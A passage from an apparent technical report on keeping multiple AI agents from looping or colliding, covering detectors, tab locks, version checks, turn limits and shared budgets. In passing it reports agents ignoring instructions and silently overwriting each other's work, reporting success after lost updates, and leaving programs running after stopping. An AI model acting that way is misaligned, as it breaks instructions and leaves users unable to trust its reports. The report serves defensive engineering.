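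An agent that pages through search results can also look stuck, since it clicks "Next" over and over. Hashing the results along with the click solves this if the fingerprint is detailed enough. Ras-agent's fingerprint might not be, because many websites give every page of results the same title and number of links.

Polling is harder to distinguish from a loop because even the results are identical. An agent that checks whether a video has finished processing may get the answer "pending" twenty times and be right to keep checking. Its log looks just like the screenshot loop's because it doesn't show that something outside the agent is going to change.

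A fixed threshold also gives polling agents very different amounts of time before they are blocked. If the limit is 20 calls, an agent that checks every second reaches it in about 20 seconds, and one that checks every minute reaches it in about 20 minutes. An agent that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it each time takes six days to make 20 checks. Doubling the wait therefore avoids false alarms and wastes few calls even if the answer never changes.

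PraisonAI recognises polling tools by words in their names, such as "check", "wait" and "ping". If it matches parts of words, as the description suggests, it would also count a shop's "checkout" and "shipping" tools as polling tools. A developer who knows which tools poll could label them directly instead.

Detectors that check only recent calls can miss slow loops. If an agent makes 40 other calls between two reversals, the first has left OpenClaw's window of 30 before the second arrives. *Tool Loop Detection*, the manual for another assistant, describes counting identical calls within a period of time, so an agent that repeats itself slowly enough would go undetected. All of these detectors would have missed the slow loop between Wikipedia's FrescoBot and Mathbot. A daily search of a page's full history for versions that keep returning could catch such loops with very little computing.

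### Measured accuracy

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements. The researchers built a stock-market assistant from a supervisor agent, a search agent and a stock agent, and recorded 1,575 runs. They labeled 57 of the runs as containing a bad cycle, meaning the agents hit a limit on repeated steps or kept regenerating information they already had. They then tried four detectors.

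| What the detector looked for | Bad cycles found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One step leading to another unusually often | 44% | 5% |
| An unusually frequent sequence of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Outputs with a similarity above 0.85 | 91% | 16% |
| A frequent sequence, confirmed by similar outputs | 86% | 62% |

For the first two, "unusually often" means more than the average by some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary. Frequent steps were a poor sign of a loop because healthy runs also repeat certain steps often. Similarity failed because the stock agent retrieved long tables of daily prices, and tables for two different companies scored as nearly the same text. Combining the rules removed most of these errors, because a false alarm then had to pass both tests.

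The combined detector found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. Its accuracy was 98%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 96% of the time. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones. They analysed recorded runs and left live detection for later.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common loops are. The combined detector flagged about 2% of the healthy runs. If one run in a thousand contained a bad cycle, the detector would raise about 23 false alarms for every real one.

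*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) measured whether repetition predicts failure. Its rule flags a step when an agent takes the same action in the same state for at least the third time. Across household, map-reading and cooking tasks, 159 of 334 runs contained a flagged step, and 135 of those 159 failed. Ending every flagged run would have stopped the other 24, which went on to succeed. The rule was least reliable on the household tasks, where 14 of the 44 flagged runs succeeded.

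Chen and colleagues' stricter rule flags a run at its first exact repeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of flagged runs and 12% of the rest. An exact repeat was therefore a clear warning sign for this model, but the model still completed about half of the flagged runs.

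## Separate tabs, locks and version checks

A detector can raise an alarm only after agents have begun to repeat themselves. Developers can also prevent collisions by giving each agent its own tab or browser, letting only one agent use a shared resource at a time, or rejecting edits based on an outdated copy.

### What separate agents still share

An agent with its own tab can't lose its page to another agent, but the two still have a lot in common.

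| Each agent has its own | The agents still share |
|---|---|
| Tab | Cookies, logins and network settings, plus everything below |
| Browser profile | The computer, plus everything below |
| Virtual machine | Any websites and online accounts they both use |

BrowserAct's *Concurrency & Isolation*, the manual for a browser tool, recommends several sessions in one browser for parallel tasks on the same account, and separate browsers for different accounts. The tool also offers sessions that start with an empty profile, but these don't keep logins.

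Separate tabs can still share network settings, which is easy to overlook. ConnectOnion, whose software lets several agents control a browser, planned to give an agent's tab its own proxy, a server that relays web traffic. *A Private Tab Is Not a Private Browser* (2026) explains that the proxy applied to the browser's whole profile, so other tabs would have used it too.

Cloudflare's *Browser*, the manual for another set of browser tools, describes one supported agent kit that gives each conversation its own tab by default but shares cookies and logins between them. If one assistant logs out of a website, the other may be logged out too. Two other kits put all conversations in the same tab unless the developer supplies an identifier for each one. Omitting the identifiers would recreate the conditions for the Cursor loop, although Cloudflare's software does tell the model when another conversation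 is working in its tab, which Cursor's two agents had no way of knowing.

Cursor's cloud agents are the most separated. According to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), each has its own virtual machine, where it can open a browser and test its work. But agents on separate machines can still log in to the same website and edit the same record.

### Who owns a tab

When agents do share a browser, the software can record which agent owns each tab and refuse commands from the others. ConnectOnion's *The second tab was not concurrent* describes how this works when two agents ask for a tab called "main" at the same moment:

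1. The software locks its list of owners, so that it handles only one of the requests.
2. It finds that nobody owns the tab, records the first agent as the owner and unlocks the list.
3. It then handles the second request, finds an owner and returns an error code.
4. It checks ownership again whenever an agent tries to act on the tab.

Without the lock in step 1, the software could look up the tab for both agents before recording either one as its owner. Both agents would then treat the tab as their own.

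The software also has to check who is making each request. ConnectOnion's first version gave out an identifier for each tab, and anyone who copied it could have controlled the tab. *A Session ID Is Not Browser Authority* (2026) therefore recommends tying ownership of a tab to a caller whose identity the software has verified.

A good refusal gives the agent information it can act on. Claudezilla is a tool that lets agents share a Firefox window. According to its manual, *Multi-Agent Coordination*, an agent that tries to close another agent's tab receives an error naming the tab and its owner. The agent then has a reason to open a different tab instead of trying to repair the page.

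Owning a tab doesn't protect an agent if another agent can take ownership just by becoming active. On Cursor's forum, jsolly (2026) reported that an agent working on one project could control a tab that belonged to another workspace. A Cursor staff member explained that all the agents in a window shared one tab, and that Cursor reassigned it to whichever agent was active.

The staff member suggested having the agent name a specific tab in every command. Otherwise, Cursor would default to the tab it had used most recently, falling back to the active tab and then to the first in the list. If the earlier version worked the same way, this would explain why asking agents to open a new tab so often failed.

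### How long to hold a lock

An agent may own a tab for an hour, but it shouldn't lock the whole browser for that long. ConnectOnion's *The Model Was Holding the Browser* (2026) describes what happened when an agent did something similar.

ConnectOnion's software handled one browser request at a time to keep agents from corrupting each other's work. Most requests were short, such as a click or a screenshot. But one command, `do`, treated an agent's entire task as a single request, including up to 200 rounds of calling the model and acting on its reply.

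One agent used `do` when its model provider had reached a spending cap. Each call to the model failed and was retried, and one attempt took more than four minutes. Three browser sessions made no progress for about forty minutes, although the browser was mostly idle. Other agents couldn't request its status.

ConnectOnion moved the model calls out of the browser's queue. An agent now sends one action at a time and occupies the browser only until that action finishes. To test the change, the developers left a model call hanging and confirmed that another program could still get an immediate reply from the browser.

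Suppose ten agents share a browser, and each spends 6.5 seconds thinking before an action that takes 0.2 seconds. If each agent holds the browser while thinking and acting, it gets one step about every 67 seconds. If each holds the browser only while acting, the ten together need it for about 2 seconds in every 6.7, so they seldom wait long.

If one lock covers the whole browser, an action in one tab has to wait for an action in another to finish. ConnectOnion found that two 200-millisecond actions in different tabs took 400 milliseconds in total with this kind of lock. With a separate lock for each tab, they could run at the same time.

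*CoAgent* tested locks that agents kept until they finished their tasks. In ten pairs of conflicting tasks, each run ten times, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. Typically, both agents began by reading widely, which locked everything they read against changes, and each then needed to change something the other had read. Undoing one agent's work and restarting that agent resolved the deadlock, but the pairs finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after the other.

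Sometimes an agent needs to take several actions without interruption, such as filling in a form and submitting it. The quickest way is to choose all the actions in advance and send them together. Cloudflare's tools allow this by having the model write a short program for each browser call. The agent can then fill in ten fields while holding the tab for perhaps a second, but it can't change its plan partway through if a field produces an unexpected error.

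### When a lock expires

An agent that crashes or loses its connection may never release its lock. ConnectOnion's software clears its record of a request when the request succeeds, fails or is cancelled. But cleanup code doesn't run if the program holding the lock freezes, so the lock should also expire after a set time. A browser call in Cloudflare's tools times out after 60 seconds by default, and stopping the agent frees the tab sooner. Neither undoes what the call has already done, so the next agent may find a half-completed form.

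The right expiry time depends on how long the agent thinks. Xu measured gaps of up to 13 seconds between looking and acting, so three actions with two pauses between them could take 26 seconds or more. A ten-second lock would often expire partway through, while a five-minute lock would make everyone else wait up to five minutes if the agent holding it crashed.

Software can instead use a short lock and keep renewing it while the agent is running. If the agent crashes, the renewals stop and the lock expires. But in ConnectOnion's stall the agent was still running, so renewals could have continued for the full forty minutes. A renewable lock therefore also needs a maximum total time.

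A slow agent may also act after losing its lock. Suppose A's lock expires at 30 seconds, B takes over at 31, and A clicks at 33. If the software checked the lock only when A first received it, A's click would still go through on the page B now controls. Checking the lock at every action prevents this.

### Checking the version

Agents can share a record without locking it if the server rejects edits based on an old version. Suppose agent A changes a customer's phone number while agent B changes the address, and each save replaces the whole record. Without the version check, the second save would undo the first agent's change.

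| Step | Agent | Action | Version on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Read the record | 7 |
| 2 | A | Saves the new phone number, based on version 7 | 8 |
| 3 | B | Tries to save the new address, based on version 7 | Still 8, because the server rejects the edit |
| 4 | B | Reads the record again and adds the address | 8 |
| 5 | B | Saves the record, based on version 8 | 9 |

Without the check, B's save in step 3 would have succeeded and restored the old phone number. Both agents would have reported success. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, call this the "lost update" problem. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

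Websites already have a standard way to do this check. The server sends a version label, called an ETag, with a page. A program that edits the page sends the label back in the If-Match header. If the label is out of date, the server returns error code 412 and leaves the page unchanged, as http.dev's *HTTP Conditional Requests* explains.

The protection is often optional. Strauss pointed out on a mailing list about the standard that a server may ignore If-Match if it doesn't create an ETag for the page. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, stricter guidance from the Welsh health service, requires a server to reject an edit that arrives without the header. *Agentic State Transfer*, a standard proposed by Jurkovikj, would require If-Match for changes made by agents. But an agent that works by clicking a Save button can't add the header itself, so it depends on the website to perform the check.

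The agent's software should track the version, because a model may copy it wrongly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checks on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, using actions proposed by small open models. When the model supplied the version number, 4.9% of the proposals led to an unsafe change. A wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the software recorded the number as the agent read the data, no proposals led to an unsafe change in the situations the check was designed for.

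The server must also check and save in one indivisible step. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the save, the check worked no better than no check at all. In a test with more natural timing, changes rarely fell in that gap, and at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. The page check built by Jiang and colleagues leaves a similar gap, so it can't remove the risk entirely.

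Version checks can also be too strict. In step 3, B's address didn't conflict with A's phone number, but the server rejected it anyway. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a version check blocked 80% of actions that were still safe after a harmless change. That share depends on the mix of changes they chose, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

They also tried checking only the facts that made an action safe. This blocked none of the safe actions, but it let through all five kinds of danger that the written conditions didn't cover. For example, it allowed an agent to delete a file that another job had just started to use.

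### Why retrying can still cause a loop

http.dev's *If-Match* explains that resending a rejected edit with the same label will fail every time. The agent has to read the page again and apply its change to the new version. If it attaches the new label to its old copy, the server will accept the edit and overwrite the other agent's work.

Clear error messages can reduce unsafe retries. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models rejected actions that had become unsafe, so retrying was always wrong. When they told the models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy, the models retried 48.2% of the time. Showing the current data lowered this to 26.6%. Stating exactly which condition had failed and its current value lowered it to 1.6%. The check would still have stopped the unsafe retries, but each one uses another call to the model.

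If each agent has one edit to make and retries correctly, they can't block each other forever. The server rejects an edit only because another one has succeeded, and each successful agent can cause at most one rejection for every agent still trying. With n agents, there are therefore at most n(n − 1)/2 rejections and n successes, or

n(n + 1)/2

attempts in all. That is 3 attempts for two agents and 55 for ten.

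The guarantee no longer holds when edits prompt more edits. *CoAgent* gives an example in which one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 64 and each agent responds to the other's changes, x becomes 32, y becomes 16, x becomes 8, and so on without end. Every edit uses the latest version, so a version check would accept them all. Priya's and Tom's assistants could likewise keep moving their meeting, raising the calendar's version number each time.

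The researchers' solution is to rank the agents before they start and have only the lower-ranked agent revise its work. The first agent sets x to 32, the second sets y to 16, and both stop. In the ten pairs of tasks, this approach was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but it produced about 5% fewer correct results.

A task with several steps can also loop if every conflict sends the agent back to the beginning. *CoAgent* found 0.95 restarts per run under version checks, and the agents used 83% more tokens than when they worked in turn. The researchers ended a run after five restarts in a row because it might otherwise never finish. Khan found that a related kind of check used only about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locks used more, up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *CoAgent*'s figures are probably higher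 because the researchers chose tasks that were sure to conflict and restarted whole tasks.

Slow agents are at a disadvantage even when nobody is looping. Suppose an ordinary program updates a record at random times, every two seconds on average, and an agent takes 6.5 seconds to prepare an edit. The chance that the record stays unchanged for that long is e^(−6.5/2), or about 4%, so the agent needs about 26 attempts on average.

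*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that rejects an agent's edit if any file the agent has read has since changed, and shows the agent what is different. STORM then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

### The two cases compared

In the reconstructed Cursor trace, agent A opens page1 at 0 seconds and agent B opens page2 in the same tab at 3 seconds. If each agent has its own tab, both carry on. If A owns the only tab, the software rejects B's request, and A keeps working at 6, 12 and 18 seconds. B can't disrupt A, but it may waste tokens by repeating the request.

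A lock that covers one action at a time would change nothing, because no two actions in the trace happen at once. B would still open page2 while A was thinking.

A 30-second lock would let A make four clicks, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 seconds, which is enough to finish a four-click task. But if A needs ten clicks, the lock expires first, B opens its page and A's work is lost. B then has the same problem, so the loop continues more slowly.

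The table compares this case with the customer record, where A changes the phone number and B changes the address.

| Measure | Page1 and page2 in one tab | Two edits to one record |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tabs or browsers | Ends the conflict | No help, since both edit the same record on the server |
| Tab ownership | Protects the owner, while the other agent waits or opens a new tab | No help if each agent has its own tab |
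| Lock for one action | No help | No help, since B can still save its old copy when its turn comes |
| Lock for a group of actions | Works if the group finishes before the lock expires | Works if the lock covers the record from reading to saving |
| Version check | Prevents wrong clicks but not the loop | Keeps both changes if B reads the record again and reapplies its edit |

A lock on the record must stay in place while the agent thinks, so a version check usually suits this case better. None of the measures can satisfy two users who want different addresses.

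### Instructions in a prompt

A developer can also tell agents not to interfere with each other. This requires no new software, but the Cursor user who asked agents to lock their browser found that it worked only sometimes. Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. If each of two agents follows the instruction with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, the chance that neither breaks it in 50 steps each is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

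Liu and colleagues compared instructions with software. They had teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite missing code in 16 projects and measured the average share of tests that passed.

| Arrangement | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% |
| Team told to keep to its assigned files | 65.4% |
| Team with a separate copy of the code for each agent | 63.8% |
| STORM | 82.5% |

The agents often ignored the instructions and silently overwrote each other's work. Separate copies prevented that but did no better overall, because the agents made incompatible choices that were hard to merge. The benefit therefore depended on what the software enforced. STORM also beat separate copies with two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. STORM's average score across projects was slightly lower than a single agent's, but it passed more tests in total because it did better on the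 large projects.

STORM's agents had instructions not to edit each other's files, but the version check was there to catch them when they did. Instructions can also tell an agent what to do when the software refuses its request. An agent that finds a tab taken could open another, work on something else, or report back to its user instead of requesting the same tab again.

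## Turn limits, budgets and stopping rules

Locks and version checks can't stop two agents from thanking each other forever, and would allow every move that Priya's and Tom's assistants make in the calendar. A limit can end both loops because it applies regardless of what the agents are doing or why, but it has to count the right thing.

### Limits in the main agent kits

| Kit | What it limits | Default | What happens at the limit |
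|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (JavaScript version) | Steps in one run | 25 | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run, including those after a handoff | 10 | The run ends with an error or with an answer the developer has prepared |
| CrewAI | Rounds of work by one agent on one task | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |
| AutoGen (later versions) | Turns taken by a team | None | If the developer has set a limit, the conversation stops |

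The LangGraph figure comes from its maker, LangChain. OpenAI describes how its kit behaves at the limit, and Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives the kit's default. CrewAI's *Agents* gives a default of 20 for that company's kit, but its *Customizing agents* gives 25, so setting the number is safer than relying on the default.

AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, can also end a conversation when a message contains an agreed word, such as "TERMINATE", so either agent can end the exchange alone. This doesn't help if the agents keep saying goodbye without writing the word.

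The numbers in the table count different things. In a LangChain forum thread, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user called nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a LangGraph limit of 50. Another member explained that each model call counts as one step, and so does each group of tools that run at the same time. The 60 tool calls had probably run in about 16 groups, for a total of 33 to 35 steps.

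By that member's formula, the default limit of 25 steps allows a simple agent 12 model calls. If the developer adds a step before each call, such as one that trims the history, the same limit allows only 8.

The limit in effect may also differ from the one the developer set. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported setting LangGraph's limit to 100, which worked on their own computer, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. Running a deliberately endless test in the deployed system would show which limit applies there.

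### How limits miss a loop

LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example of a loop in which step A always leads to step B and B always leads back to A. Both count toward the same limit, so by default the run ends after 25 steps.

Giving each agent its own turn counter may never end a loop. Kumar's *The “Ping-Pong” Effect* describes a coder and a reviewer whose counters reset whenever they receive work. Suppose each may take 20 turns per visit, and the coder uses six while the reviewer uses three. Neither agent reaches its limit, and after 50 rounds they have taken 450 turns. A single limit of 40 turns for the pair would stop them in the fifth round.

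In OpenAI's kit, a handoff doesn't reset the turn count, because the second agent continues the same run. A final answer ends the run, and each new email starts another with its own limit of ten turns, so two agents can keep emailing each other forever.

Nested limits multiply. If each of LangGraph's 25 steps runs an agent from OpenAI's kit with its limit of ten turns, the program can make 250 model calls. If the software also retries each failed call twice, the total can reach 750, even though no single setting is higher than 25.

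A limit on one agent doesn't limit its partner. Suppose agent A may spend $5 and agent B has no limit. After A stops, B can keep sending reminders or start a fresh copy of A with another $5.

### One budget for the whole exchange

These failures have a common remedy, which is to charge everything the agents do to one budget. Suppose the budget is B, every model or tool call uses at least c of it, and nothing the agents do can refill it. After n calls they have used at least nc, so

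n ≤ B/c.

The bound applies no matter which agent makes a call, so it still holds if agents hand work over, start copies of themselves or begin new runs.

Before each call, the software has to check the remaining budget and deduct the call from it in a single step. If it checks first and deducts later, two agents can both read that one turn is left and both use it.

It makes sense to budget turns, money and time together. Deadlocked agents take no turns and spend nothing, so only a time limit ends their wait. But a time limit alone allows a lot of activity. The programs that Anthropic's agents wrote to request places in a queue could make 3,600 requests in two minutes.

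Kumar gives 100,000 tokens and about 120 seconds as example limits for a whole job. If the agents reread the full history each time, 100,000 tokens cover 31 turns of 200 tokens each. If every turn also adds a 2,500-token web page, they cover only eight turns, too few to fill in a ten-field form one field at a time. These limits might suit a short chat, but they would cut off a lot of ordinary browser work.

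When agents start each other through separate programs, the count has to pass from one program to the next. Bubble, a service for building web applications, does this for automatic workflows. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a limit, 10 by default, on how many times in a row workflows may schedule themselves or each other. If a chain exceeds the limit, Bubble ends the workflow and emails the application's administrators.

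A limit on the length of a reply chain doesn't limit how many branches it has. Ten agents that answer every message in a group chat would write billions of replies by round 10, even though no chain is longer than ten. One solution is to divide the remaining budget at each branch. If a message with 100 replies left goes to four agents, each gets 25 instead of a copy of the full 100, which would allow 400 in total.

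A shared budget needs someone who can enforce it for every agent. If the two assistants belong to different companies, each company may be able to limit only its own assistant, a problem email programs also have.

### Rules for automatic email

Suppose two people go on holiday and both switch on automatic replies. One program answers a message from the other person's address, the other program answers the answer, and the mailboxes fill up. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set out an internet standard for preventing this. Its main rules for holiday notices are:

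1. Mark every automatic reply with a field called Auto-Submitted.
2. Don't answer a message that carries this mark.
3. Don't send the same notice to the same sender more than once in several days, with seven days as the default.
4. Send each reply to only one address.

The marks end a loop immediately if one program adds them and the other obeys them. They don't help if the other program neither adds nor obeys them, because its replies then look like a person's mail. The seven-day rule still works in that case, because only one program needs to follow it. After answering an address, that program sends no further notice there for a week, whatever comes back.

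The rule about one address keeps replies from multiplying. Moore uses the programmers' term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a fault in which one message triggers several others, and each of those triggers several more. Ten agents that each answered every message in a group chat would cause the same fault.

Moore also recommends sending a holiday notice only if the incoming message lists the absent person's address as a recipient. That way, someone who writes to a mailing list doesn't get a notice from every member on holiday. Similarly, OpenClaw's agents by default answer only those group chat messages that mention them. But two agents can still loop if A ends its answer with "@B, what do you think?" and B ends its reply by asking A the same.

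Moore did not consider how the rules would work outside email. Some need changing for agents, because a question from another agent might need an answer, while a holiday notice never does. Ignoring other agents is a sensible default if the developer can list exceptions, as Devin's customers can with review bots, but those exceptions need their own limit.

A limit of, say, five replies to each sender per task would work even if a model worded its thanks differently every time, whereas a limit on identical replies wouldn't be enough.

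The sending software should add the label that identifies an agent, because a model may omit it. Claude Code has replied to its own comments when posting through a person's account. Labels also depend on the sender's honesty. Moore warns that email addresses are easy to forge, and a program that keeps changing its address could get around a limit on each sender, though a limit on total replies would still apply.

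All of these rules work only if a program can stay silent, so an agent's software needs to accept "no reply" as a result and send nothing, as OpenClaw does.

### Random delays before retrying

Delays can end a standoff in which two agents keep blocking each other at the same moment, but not if both agents wait the same length of time. In the earlier example, two assistants each need both the project plan and the calendar. If each gives up its document when it can't get the other one, and both wait exactly ten seconds before trying again, they get stuck again.

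Now suppose each waits a random time between 0 and T, and needs time d between taking its first document and its second. They get stuck again only if they start within d of each other, which has probability

1 − (1 − d/T)².

If an assistant thinks for 6.5 seconds between taking the first document and taking the second, waits of up to 13 seconds leave a 75% chance of another collision, and waits of up to a minute leave about a 20% chance. If ordinary code takes both documents within a tenth of a second, the chance is only about 2%, even with waits of up to 13 seconds.

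Programmers often double the range after each failure, which they call exponential backoff. If T starts at 2d, the chances of a collision on the first four attempts are 75%, 44%, 23% and 12%. Fewer than one pair in a hundred would collide all four times. With doubling, the developer also doesn't have to know in advance what range the agents will need. OpenAI's kit uses backoff when it finds a stored conversation locked and retries.

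The random number should come from ordinary code, not from the model, because copies of a model might choose the same delay. In *DPBench*, though, advice to wait at random was enough to prevent deadlocks in the games tested.

Random delays break ties, but they don't resolve disagreements. Priya's and Tom's assistants would just move the meeting back and forth less often.

### What to do when a limit or alarm goes off

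The simplest response is to warn the model and let it continue. Whether this works probably depends on the warning. Mythos Preview kept talking even though it could describe the loop it was in. But in tests by Zheng and colleagues, specific error messages sharply reduced unsafe retries. Those tests involved single rejected actions, not loops, but they suggest that a specific warning such as "Another agent has opened page2 in this tab four times" would work better than "You may be stuck".

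The software can also force a change, for example by blocking the repeated action, adding randomness or restarting the agent with an empty context. Randomness can get a model out of a loop, as it did in the maze experiment, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead. An empty context removes the repeated text that encourages more repetition, but it also removes the record of what failed. Including a short list of failed attempts in the new context might avoid both problems.

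A coordinator can notice a loop that neither agent sees. Kumar suggests a supervisor that counts how often a task bounces between agents and stops the exchange, or calls in a person, when the count gets too high. Coordinators don't always help, and *Worse Together* reports mixed results with lead agents. The coordinator's own turns also have to count toward the budget, because a task can loop through the coordinator too.

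If two users want different things, they should decide between them. OpenAI's kit can pause a run until a person approves an action, then resume it from its saved state. The pause might last all night, so an agent should release any tab or document it holds before waiting. It also helps to ask a question the person can answer quickly, such as "Priya wants Tuesday and Tom wants Thursday. Which should it be?"

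A run that stops at its turn limit should report what is finished and what isn't. Many programs don't do this. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's agent kit describes hitting the limit and being unable to retrieve the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. The user caught the error and tried one more round, but got the same error.

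LangGraph's error also prevents the program from returning its result normally. The reply to nirgi recommends saving the state after every step, or setting a second, lower limit that ends the run cleanly. In its example, the agent stops after 15 model calls or 60 tool calls, and LangGraph's own limit of 200 steps is a last resort. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a program can stop just before the limit and return what it has. The agent could use its last turn to write the report.

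CrewAI requires an agent that reaches its limit to give its best answer, so the work done so far isn't all lost. But if the answer doesn't mention the limit, the user can't tell it from a finished one.

Saved work makes a stopped run easy to resume, but if the software automatically continues every stopped run with a fresh allowance, the limit only pauses the loop. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a developer asks how a main agent could retry a group of steps that has hit its limit without restarting the same loop. The retry needs something new, such as the missing information or a decision from the user.

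Nobody seems to have compared these responses on the same set of loops, so for now the order in which to try them depends largely on the resources each one requires. A warning uses a few tokens, while asking a person takes that person's time.

### How high to set the limit

An agent that hits a limit may be stuck, or it may just have a long task. Narrative's *Max iterations exceeded*, the manual for another agent service, lists both as causes of the error. It suggests a limit of 3 rounds for trivial requests and 8 to 15 for multi-step research. LangChain also warns that complex programs can reach its default limit without looping, and shows how to raise it to 1,000. If the agents reread everything at each step, they read about 1,500 times as much text in a loop of 1,000 steps as in one of 25.

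To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 2% of runs loop forever and each of the others has a 10% chance of finishing on any turn.

| Limit | Useful runs it cuts off | Share of stopped runs that are loops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 35% | 6% |
| 25 turns | 7% | 22% |
| 50 turns | 0.5% | 80% |
| 100 turns | 0.003% | 99.9% |

Nearly all runs that reach 10 turns are useful, but a run that reaches 100 is almost certainly stuck. A developer could therefore set a low limit to check on the agent, with a warning or a question to the user, and a high limit to stop it. The right limits depend on how long real tasks take, which the developer can learn from records of finished runs.

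Even a well-chosen limit can stop an agent at a bad moment. For example, an assistant moving a meeting might reach its limit after deleting the old calendar entry but before adding the new one, leaving no meeting on the calendar. If it adds the new entry first, the worst outcome is a duplicate, which is easier to spot and fix.

Some actions can't be arranged so safely. If an agent has emailed 30 of 80 customers when it stops, the next run needs a list of those 30, or it will email them again. The software that stops an agent should also stop any programs and scheduled jobs the agent started. Ash's two endless programs used no model turns after it wrote them, so a limit on turns would have left them running.
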